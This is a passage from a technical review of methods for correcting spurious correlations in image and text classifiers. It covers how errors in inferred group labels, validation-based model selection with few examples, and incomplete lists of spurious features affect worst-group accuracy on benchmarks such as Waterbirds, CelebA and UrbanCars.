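Among the landbirds, the test flags 130 of the 184 images on water but also 256 images on land. Landbirds on water therefore get

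25% × 130/386 + 25% × 54/3,296 = 8.8%

of the weight, where the second term comes from the 54 images that the test missed. The same calculation for waterbirds on land gives 13.2%. The table also shows what would happen if the test made only one of the two kinds of error:

| | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the raw data | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Share of the flagged images in the class | 34% | 51% |
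| Weight with the test's flags | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Weight if it missed nothing but made the same false flags | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Weight if it made no false flags but missed the same images | 25.4% | 25.4% |

The flags help because they make the background less useful during training. A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of the raw data but on 78% of the reweighted data, about the same as with 5% random noise in the earlier example.

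False flags reduce these groups' weight more than misses do, despite Kumar's view that recall matters more than precision. Removing every false flag would almost triple the weight of landbirds on water, while finding every missed image would raise it only from 8.8% to 10.5%.

Misses also do harm that these totals don't show. A missed landbird on water gets only about a third of the weight it had in the raw data. If the test made no false flags, the 39 waterbirds on land that it found would carry almost a quarter of the total weight. Each would count about 31 times as much as in standard training, which would make it easier for the network to memorise those images.

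Just Train Twice and RAD increase the weight of flagged examples by a tunable factor, which can partly compensate for a flagged set diluted by errors. But wrongly flagged examples get the same extra weight. With Kumar's flags, landbirds on water could never make up more than 34% of the weight on landbirds, however large the factor.

### Wrong class labels

Wrong class labels are especially harmful to methods that look for minority examples among a model's mistakes, because these methods flag mislabelled examples too. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* measures the effect by flipping class labels at random in the data used to refit the last layer:

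| Worst-group accuracy | 0% wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF, Waterbirds | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| RAD, Waterbirds | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| RAD, CelebA | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Upweighting with true attribute labels, Waterbirds | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| SELF after label cleaning, Waterbirds | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| RAD after label cleaning, Waterbirds | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |

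This version of SELF finetunes the last layer only on misclassified examples, favoring those with the highest loss. These are the examples most likely to have wrong labels, so the new layer learns mainly from wrong labels and its accuracy ends up far below 50%. RAD keeps the rest of the data and does better when there is little label noise, but its accuracy also collapses as the noise increases. Upweighting with true attribute labels is much less sensitive to the noise because it doesn't use misclassifications to choose which examples to upweight. This is a good reason to use a list of attributes when the list is reliable but the class labels are not.

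The cleaning step replaces each class label with the majority label among the image's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. This works because a trained network usually places images of the same class close together. It is less likely to work for attribute labels, because a network trained only to separate the classes may not separate the attribute values as clearly.

Cleaning can also make correct labels wrong. On Colored MNIST, accuracy fell when the vote included too many neighbours, probably because some small clusters lie closer to the other class than to their own. Minority examples are likely to be most at risk, because their spurious feature moves them closer to the other class.

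### When detection finds a different feature

Suppose a detector sorts Waterbirds by the size of the bird, which is unrelated to the background. Balancing the four inferred groups gives each class half of the weight, but 5% of the waterbirds are still on land and 5% of the landbirds are still on water, so each minority group has 2.5% of the total weight. A model that used only the background would still be right 95% of the time, so the size labels correct for the background no better than random labels would.

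A detected feature may also overlap with the intended one, as when GIC grouped celebrity faces by something closer to hair length than to gender. Han and Zou call this "semantic consistency", because the method groups images that look alike even when the human labels separate them. They argue this can help some correction methods, and suggest combining GIC's groups with human-defined ones when both are available. Inferred labels that disagree with the attribute list are therefore not always mistaken, although the disagreement lowers their measured accuracy.

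### SpRAy labels on small datasets

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy can replace true attribute labels when minority examples are extremely scarce. They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions with 800 training and 200 validation images each. In the symmetric versions, each class has a minority group with 1% of the data. In the asymmetric versions, only one class does, and the other class is split evenly between the attribute values. Each minority group has eight training and two validation images. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images in their natural proportions.

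| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Usable SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Both versions |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark | Symmetric version |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | Neither version |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in breast tissue samples | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals | Asymmetric version |
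| Follicles | Layers of cells in an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | Yes |

SpRAy gave usable labels in five of the nine settings. The labels were nearly perfect for Squares, where the spurious feature is simple and covers most of the image. They were worst for CelebA Smiling, where SpRAy placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark and only six belonged there. The other 24 were just 5% of the 490 unsmiling faces with a faint watermark, but they outnumbered the ten with a bold one. A method that balanced the groups using these labels would give those ten faces about 5% of the total weight instead of 25%.

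In other cases, SpRAy clustered images by a feature that the researchers had not planned to study. Some Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, all the images with a bar happened to show healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender.

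These clusters might reveal real problems. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the network may well have learned to use it. Delzer and Bender could not measure the effect of correcting for these features because nobody had labelled them. A correction based on the bar would have left the colour cast in place and counted as a failure in their evaluation. Small samples make such accidental features more likely, and a rare but conspicuous one can hide a more important feature.

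The five successes also overstate what SpRAy can do automatically. Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, after trying different network layers and settings. A middle layer worked better than a late one for Squares, but most of the other datasets needed one of the last layers. Clearer heatmaps did not reliably give clearer clusters. The researchers knew which spurious feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

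### Correction with true and inferred labels

Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 per setting and applied every correction method to it. They ran each method that needs attribute labels twice, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. The table shows worst-group accuracy with true labels before the slash and with SpRAy labels after it. The last row shows accuracy averaged over all groups and all five settings.

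| | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD (no group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 / 5.0 | 50.3 / 49.0 | 37.3 / 39.7 | 53.6 / 75.2 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 / 45.2 | 58.8 / 56.0 | 63.0 / 32.2 | 81.0 / 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 / 18.8 | 4.8 / 40.8 | 27.6 / 34.6 | 32.6 / 12.6 | 51.2 |
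| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 / 57.5 | 75.6 / 38.6 | 65.3 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 59.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Average over groups and settings | 63.7 | 69.6 / 65.7 | 71.0 / 70.2 | 77.6 / 74.3 | 79.1 / 75.8 | 85.0 |

On average, the inferred labels preserved about a third of the improvement for deep feature reweighting, nearly 80% for the two ClArC methods and 90% for group DRO. These averages leave out the four settings where SpRAy produced no usable labels.

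The most concerning result is for Camelyon17, where SpRAy labels lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. Both ClArC methods also scored below the uncorrected network.

Diluted weights probably don't explain this. About a third of the labels for healthy tissue were wrong, but healthy images were evenly split between the hospitals, so these errors would hardly change the groups' weights after balancing. Nine of the 11 labels in the rare group were right, which would give that group about 20% of the weight.

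Chance may explain much of the 37-point drop on Camelyon17. Accuracy changed by not much less on Squares, even though SpRAy's labels there were almost identical to the true ones. Projective ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 63.0% to 32.2% on one version of Squares, and RR-ClArC's rose from 53.6% to 75.2% on the other.

This instability comes mainly from the choice of settings. Delzer and Bender kept the candidate with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set, where a minority group has only two images. Getting one more image right raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average of the four groups by 12.5. A search over many candidates can therefore select one that got both images right by luck. This also explains how worse labels sometimes led to better results, as when group DRO rose from 4.8% to 40.8% on CelebA Smiling.

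The same problem occurs on Follicles with true labels. The selected Projective ClArC model had an average group accuracy of 76.6%, below the 78.3% that the method reached with SpRAy labels. Changing only how the concept direction was calculated would have raised the accuracy with true labels to 81.1%, but the selected version did better on the validation images.

Wrong labels make model selection even less reliable. On CelebA Smiling, RR-ClArC did much worse with labels inferred by SpRAy than with true labels, but one of its 20 highest-scoring candidates would have nearly matched the true-label result. Training with the inferred labels therefore produced a better model that selection with the same labels failed to pick.

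Comparisons between the methods also need some caution, because deep feature reweighting and group DRO were not used in their usual way. Deep feature reweighting normally uses held-out images, but here it had to reuse training images, usually only 32. In most settings the network already classified all of these correctly, so the method could learn little from them. On Follicles, deep feature reweighting had 372 images, some of which the network still misclassified, and it achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct a network that had usually already fitted its training data.

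### What CFKD needs instead of group labels

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and the second highest in two more. It was the only method that clearly improved both versions of CelebA Blond, where average group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.1% and from 76.2% to 87.2%. It avoids errors in group labels by not using any:

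1. An image generator changes each training and validation image as little as possible until the biased network changes its answer.
2. A teacher decides whether the class has really changed. If a face now has a smile, it has. If only the watermark is bolder, it hasn't.
3. When the class has not changed, the method adds the new image to the data with its original label. Many of these images belong to the rare groups.
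4. The network's last layer trains further on the enlarged dataset.

The method can therefore create minority examples even if the original data contains none. In theory, it can also handle several spurious features at once, because it makes several different changes to each image.

But the teacher has to supply a lot of information. Delzer and Bender generated four changed images for each original, so a dataset of 1,000 images requires about 4,000 judgements. In practice, a human expert would make them, but in the experiments the teacher was a second network trained on a version of the data with equally large groups. CFKD thus benefited from balanced data that the other methods did not have. Its advantage in the table shows what a reliable teacher can contribute, but not that the method works without supervision.

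On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging whether a generated image is realistic and what class it shows requires expertise in tissue samples. A human teacher without that expertise would have the same difficulty.

Bender was also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote a follow-up in 2025. Their study is therefore an independent test of the older methods, but not of CFKD, which performed best.

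## Group labels used in tuning and model selection

Many automatic methods find minority examples in the training data without group labels, but researchers still use group labels on a validation set to choose the settings and the final model. Delzer and Bender's two-image validation groups are an extreme version of this problem.

Just Train Twice uses group labels on the validation set for tuning. Liu and colleagues used worst-group validation error to choose the stopping epoch, the extra weight on misclassified examples, the learning rate and the strength of the ℓ2 penalty. They disclose this in their abstract, and they concluded that these labels are essential for tuning.

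More recent work also often uses group labels for tuning or model selection. In its comparison, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. *ProME* (2026) trains its networks without group labels, but then uses validation data with group labels to compare candidate networks, refit the last layer and choose the final model. POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), normally uses group labels to build a reference set and select models.

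Others have tried to do without these labels at every stage. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) proposed uLA, and *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) proposed XRM. LaBonte and colleagues also tested a simple baseline with nothing to tune, which refits the last layer on held-out examples balanced only by class. The entries for EIIL and Automatic Feature Reweighting below follow Pezeshki and colleagues' classification.

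| Method | Group labels used in training | Group labels used in tuning and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training examples | Settings and final model |
| Deep feature reweighting | Held-out set, for the last layer | Strength of the penalty |
| Just Train Twice | None | Stopping epoch, extra weight, learning rate, ℓ2 penalty |
| EIIL | None | How long to train the reference model |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | None | Settings |
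| SELF | None | Final model |
| ProME | Held-out set, for the last layer | Candidates, penalty and final model |
| POTER | Reference set | Settings and final model |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | None | None |
| Blur test | None | None |
| uLA | None | None |
| XRM | None | None |

Researchers sometimes disagree about which results used group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues list the accuracies of Liu and colleagues' standard model as obtained without group labels for the validation data, while Pezeshki and colleagues list the same figures as obtained with them.

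### Choosing between models with two examples

If a minority group has only two validation images, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose model A is right on 80% of such images in general and model B on 50%. Their chances of each score are:

| Measured accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 25% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 100% | 64% | 25% |

If the two models' errors are independent, B scores higher 11% of the time and they tie 33% of the time. Someone who breaks ties at random would therefore choose the worse model about 27% of the time, losing 30 points of accuracy on the group each time.

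This gets worse when the search includes more models. If it includes A and 19 models like B, at least one of the 19 will almost certainly get both images right, so A is selected only about 13% of the time. A random choice would select A 5% of the time.

The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, it is 28 percentage points for two images, 3.5 points for the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, and 3.0 points for the 182 blond men in CelebA's. Even on these benchmarks, a lead of one or two points on the validation set is weak evidence that one candidate is better.

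Delzer and Bender used the validation score to choose which network layer to correct. On one version of CelebA Blond, the validation score was highest at layer 1 but the test score was highest at layer 6, so their rule selected a model that generalised worse.

Tuning by worst-group loss can work poorly when there is little data. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares it with tuning by total loss. With 26,000 training examples per run, tuning by worst-group loss gave better worst-group results. With 260, it was unreliable and could lead to a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss.

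LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF is robust even with 1% of the group labels for model selection. They use half of the validation set for model selection, so 1% would be about six images on Waterbirds. That is hardly enough to rank the candidate models, which suggests that SELF's results don't depend much on its settings.

### What each loss of labels costs

In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues measured how much performance drops when attribute labels are missing from training, and then from validation as well. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the best one with three random seeds. Without training attributes, methods such as group DRO treated each class as a group. Without validation attributes, they selected models by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, which requires only class labels.

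Seventeen algorithms could run in all three settings. Their average worst-group accuracies were:

| Attributes known in | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 78.4 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 66.5 |
| Validation only | 74.5 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| Neither | 74.4 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 59.7 |

The drop from the first row to the second exaggerates the value of training labels, because the selection method also changed. When attributes were known everywhere, Yang and colleagues chose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best result each algorithm could reach. Even the CelebA result for standard training, which never uses group labels, fell from 62.6% to 57.6% between the two settings.

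The second drop is the cost of losing validation labels. Yang and colleagues describe it as less than 2 points on average across their 12 datasets. But two of those datasets have no attribute labels, so removing the labels can't change their results. The cost is close to zero on Waterbirds and 5.7 points on CelebA, where some methods lose much more:

| CelebA worst-group accuracy | Training and validation | Validation only | Neither |
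|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 70.0 | 66.0 | 48.3 |
| Group DRO | 89.0 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.4 | 86.3 | 73.7 |

Without any group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than standard training. It is uncertain how much worse it did without labels than with them, because its results with labels varied by more than 10 points between runs.

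### Selection by worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues also compared rules for deciding when to stop training. For each rule, they measured how far worst-group test accuracy fell short of the best that the same model reached at any point in training:

| Stop when this is highest on the validation set | Average over six datasets | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −1.8 | −5.0 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | −2.7 | −4.4 |
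| AUC | −8.4 | −12.2 |
| Overall accuracy | −15.0 | −18.6 |

When there are no group labels, worst-class accuracy is a better criterion for selecting models than overall accuracy. Part of its advantage comes from class imbalance. On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, selecting models by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4 points, compared with 30.9 for overall accuracy. A model can score well overall on such data while doing badly on a rare class, and worst-class accuracy reveals this even if nobody has labelled the patients' race or sex.

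How well it detects reliance on a spurious feature depends on the validation set. Suppose two models classify blond people and waterbirds with these accuracies:

| | Majority group | Minority group | Whole class in CelebA | Whole class in Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 92.3% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 89.4% | 85.0% |

Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set are men, so errors on them barely affect the class accuracy, and model A looks better. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so model B looks better on the same measure. This probably explains why removing the validation set's group labels barely hurt results on Waterbirds.

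Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure of model quality. Yang and colleagues found that it tends to rise as worst-class precision falls. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, and worst-class precision is the lowest value across classes. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but worst-class precision fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Selecting by worst-group accuracy therefore favours models that find more members of a rare class but also produce more false positives, which may be a bad tradeoff in medical diagnosis.

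### Inferring the groups for validation

Tsirigotis and colleagues make two criticisms of methods that claim not to need group labels. The methods still need them for model selection, and they assume that every combination of class and attribute occurs in the training data. uLA is meant to remove the first dependence:

1. Pretrain a network on the training images without any labels, for example by teaching it to recognise two altered versions of the same image.
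2. Freeze it and fit a linear classifier for the task on its features. This classifier's predictions stand in for the spurious attribute.
3. Train a second network, starting from the pretrained one, with η × log P(class | first classifier's prediction) added to its score for each class. The setting η controls the size of the correction.
4. Remove the added term when using the second network.

For instance, suppose the first classifier on Waterbirds predicts "waterbird" whenever it sees water. In the training data, 85% of the images with water show waterbirds, so with η = 1 the added term for these images is −0.16 for "waterbird" and −1.91 for "landbird". The second network's own score for "landbird" has to be about 1.75 higher than its score for "waterbird" to make the two classes equally likely. It therefore gains little from learning the background, which the added term already covers,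 and more from learning to recognise the bird.

For model selection, uLA groups the validation images by their class and the first classifier's prediction, so two classes give four inferred groups. It then selects the model with the highest average accuracy across the groups, or the one with the highest accuracy on its worst group. Tsirigotis and colleagues found that selecting by worst-group accuracy works better when there are few classes.

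| Worst-group accuracy | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (also uses training labels) | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Logit correction, an earlier method similar to uLA | Yes | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| uLA | No | 86.1 | 86.5 |

On CelebA, uLA comes within about 2 points of methods that use validation labels, although its result varied by 3.7 points between runs. The CelebA result is stronger evidence than the Waterbirds result because CelebA's validation set is skewed.

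The first classifier has to make the right kind of errors, because if it fits all the images, its predictions match the classes and the score becomes ordinary accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on small photographs with artificial corruptions that usually matched the class. The label-free validation score correlated with group-balanced test accuracy at 0.82 when the first network was pretrained without labels, and at 0.69 when it was trained on the labels from the start.

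### When a combination is missing

To test their second criticism, Tsirigotis and colleagues used MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. The task is to identify the object's shape, and colour is the spurious attribute. In training, each shape appears in only some of the six colours. The test set contains every combination equally often.

| Colours per shape in training | Share of test combinations seen in training | Standard training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | uLA |
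|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 91.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 98.1 |

A model that got every familiar combination right and every new one wrong would have an accuracy equal to the share in the second column. The older methods do little better, even group DRO with true attribute labels. Reweighting can't help a group with no examples. Validation labels don't help either, since the same combinations are missing from the validation set.

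uLA does much better, but apparently not because it infers the groups well. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the improvement to the pretraining, which the other methods in the table did not have. Using true colour labels in uLA's correction gave much better results than using its inferred ones, so detection remains an unsolved part of this task.

### XRM

XRM infers groups for both the training and validation sets, so any list-based method can use them for training and tuning:

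1. Split the training images at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. As training goes on, look at the prediction for each image by the network that doesn't train on it. If the prediction is wrong, replace the image's label with it, with a probability that rises with the network's confidence. For two classes, this probability is 2p − 1, where p is the confidence, so a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time.
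3. Repeat with different settings and keep the pair of networks with the most changed labels at the end.
4. Put every image that either network misclassifies, according to its original label, in one group for its class, and the rest in another.

XRM's label changes reinforce any reliance on the spurious feature. For example, changing the label of a landbird on water to "waterbird" pushes the network that trains on that image further toward using the background. XRM can therefore choose its settings by counting label changes. On Waterbirds, nearly all the changed labels were in the two minority groups, and settings that produced more changes led to higher worst-group accuracy after retraining.

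Pezeshki and colleagues then trained and tuned group DRO with three kinds of groups:

| Groups used by group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 67.3 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 66.6 |
| XRM's groups | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Human-labelled groups | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

With group DRO, the averages are almost the same, at 80.4% for XRM's groups and 80.5% for human labels. With subsampling as the correction method, however, XRM's groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 87.1% and 71.1% for human labels.

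Pezeshki and colleagues also report that Just Train Twice averages 76.2% with validation labels and 58.9% without them. The difference overstates what the labels contribute, because the first figure comes from published results with one set-up, while the second matches Yang and colleagues' results with another. On Waterbirds, the first set-up gave 86.7% with labels, and the second gave 71.2% without them. But Just Train Twice scored only 71.0% with validation labels in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so the labels did not improve its score there.

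XRM has the same weakness as EIIL when the easy feature is the core feature. On MCOLOR, where colour is the core feature, standard training scored 85% and XRM with group DRO scored 57%. When colour was still the core feature but predicted the label less well than shape did, the scores were 75% and 40%. Counting label changes can't detect that a core feature has been treated as spurious, because the count favours networks that rely on the easy feature, spurious or not. The inferred validation groups contain the same mistake, so a model that wrongly ignores colour would look like an improvement. Human-labelled validation groups would show the drop in accuracy.

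### How much of the gap remains

The newest evidence on selection without group labels comes mostly from Waterbirds, where POTER reaches 90.9% worst-group accuracy with validation group labels. Without them, it uses the whole validation set as its reference, selects models by average validation accuracy, and reaches 89.3%. But half of the images in this validation set belong to minority groups, so a model that used only the background would score 50% and lose to almost any other candidate. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* limits its conclusion to cases where the validation data resemble the test data. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the validation set, so average accuracy would barely drop if a model failed on them.

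LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced baseline shows a similar difference. It reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, about the same as their version of deep feature reweighting (92.4%). On CelebA it reached 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for deep feature reweighting. XRM and uLA come much closer to list-based methods on CelebA, so skewed validation data doesn't rule out model selection without group labels. Both methods depend on the spurious feature being easier to learn than the core one.

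### When a labelled validation set is worth having

Using a few hundred group labels can be sensible, because collecting them may be less expensive than choosing a bad model. If someone already suspects that a model relies on the background, labelling the backgrounds in a validation set is also a direct way to check whether a correction has worked. However, a method that uses these labels is not free of annotations. A paper can avoid giving that impression by reporting how many group labels it used and for which decisions, as Liu and colleagues did.

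The number of labels this requires depends on how rare the minority groups are. With 100 examples in a group, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 4 percentage points. In data as skewed as the Waterbirds training set, about 5% of each class has the wrong background, so finding 100 examples for each minority group would require labelling about 4,000 images, which is most of the training set. The actual validation set has balanced backgrounds, so its 1,199 images are enough. For MultiNLI, where a word search supplies the labels, labelling would take almost no effort.

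Pezeshki and colleagues object that using a validation set with group labels defeats the purpose of automatic detection, because those labels are often enough to retrain the last layer. Yang and colleagues' CelebA results support this. When attributes were known only in validation, deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer, scored 86.3% and Just Train Twice scored 66.0%. A detector tuned with group labels should therefore have to beat last-layer retraining on the same labels.

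## Tests with several or unlisted spurious features

Even when two methods use the same tuning labels, the usual benchmarks can make both look better than they would on new data. Waterbirds and CelebA each have one official spurious attribute, which has two values and was known in advance. A list-based method therefore always gets a complete list. An automatic method has only one feature to find, and networks trained on Waterbirds learn that feature first. Neither method is penalized if the corrected model starts relying on another spurious feature, because nobody has labelled one.

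*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) still uses the Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments tests. Even the official CivilComments list of eight identities omits some of the features that UNMASK found. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for testing one narrow task whose groups and features are known beforehand.

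### A list with one feature missing

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars with two spurious features. They pasted each car onto a background and put another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a stop sign. Country cars usually appear in places like forest roads, next to things like cows. Within each class, the background and the object vary independently. With the 4,000 training images per class given in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, each class divides up roughly like this:

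| | Usual object | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 3,610 | 190 |
| Unusual background | 190 | 10 |

Suppose the list names only the background. Balancing the groups then gives each combination of class and background a quarter of the total weight, and the weights within each class become:

| | Usual object | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Unusual background | 47.5% | 2.5% |

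A model that uses only the background is now right half the time, but one that uses only the object is still right 95% of the time, because balancing did not change the object's correlation with the label.

An evaluation with the same list would miss the problem if the object were as strongly correlated with the class in the test data. The object-only model would score 95% in all four listed groups, so its worst-group accuracy would appear to be 95%. Adding object labels would split the data into eight groups, and the model's worst-group accuracy would be zero.

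Subsampling also discards useful images. It keeps 200 images from each listed group, so the number of images per class with an unusual object falls from 200 to about 20. The network then has very few examples in which the object is misleading.

An incomplete list does less harm when the unlisted feature occurs together with a listed one. If every alley had a stop sign, balancing the backgrounds would balance the objects too.

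### Correcting for one feature can expose another

Li and colleagues tested this on balanced validation and test sets. The table shows how far accuracy on unusual images differs from average accuracy, which they weighted by the training proportions:

| Method | Labels used in training | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
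| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

When the list included only one of the two features, every method narrowed the gap for that feature and widened it for the other. Subsampling did the most damage, as might be expected from the loss of unusual images. An incomplete list still helped somewhat on images where both features were unusual (last column).

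In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains this mixture of gains and losses with a linear model. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p has a strength of ln(p / (1 − p)). The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the right class, subtracts those that point to the wrong one, and classifies the image correctly if the total is positive. Correcting for a feature removes it from the sum. Alavi corrects for a feature by randomising it in the training images, which in this example gives the same proportions as balancing.

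The background and the object each have a strength of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Suppose the car's own shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, a strength of 2.20. For images where the shape points to the right class, the totals are:

| | Before | After correcting for the background |
|---|---|---|
| Only background unusual | 2.20 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14 |
| Only object unusual | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |
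| Both unusual | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.68 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |

Before the correction, a usual background offset the effect of an unusual object in the same image. The correction removes that offset, so the model misclassifies such images even though it gives the object no more weight than before. Li and colleagues describe the wider gaps as increased reliance on the unlisted feature, but a gap can widen without any such increase.

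In this model, correcting for more spurious features never lowers worst-group accuracy. The correction doesn't have to cover all of them, because the model classifies all these groups correctly once the core feature is stronger than the remaining spurious features combined.

Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting for both features raised it to 98.2%. A harder test used cats and dogs with eight artificial features. Correcting for four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on groups where only some of the other four were misleading.

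### Automatic methods may find only one of the features

Detection doesn't necessarily solve the problem of an incomplete list. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that a standard network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time after one epoch and the object 60.6% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The feature that an early model's errors reveal therefore depends on when its training stops:

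| Method | First model trained for | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 epoch | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 epochs | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

After one epoch both methods mainly corrected for the background, and after two they mainly corrected for the object. A user who didn't know about both features couldn't see this from the overall accuracy.

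Tests that edit the input can also miss spurious features when there are several of them. In Alavi's experiment with eight features, changing one rarely changed the prediction because the other seven still pointed to the same class. A test that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the model's score found all eight.

Li and colleagues' own correction, Last Layer Ensemble, requires a complete list of the types of spurious feature but no labels for individual images. For each type, it edits the training images, for example by swapping backgrounds, and trains a separate last layer on the results. Another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets for a new image. On UrbanCars, this method reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

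### A feature missing from ImageNet's list

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found an unlisted feature in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the validation images of cartons do, so using the watermark doesn't improve a model's score on the ordinary test.

The ImageNet-W test set adds a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. This reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Larger models were less affected, but CLIP's accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points, even though it was trained on hundreds of millions of images or more.

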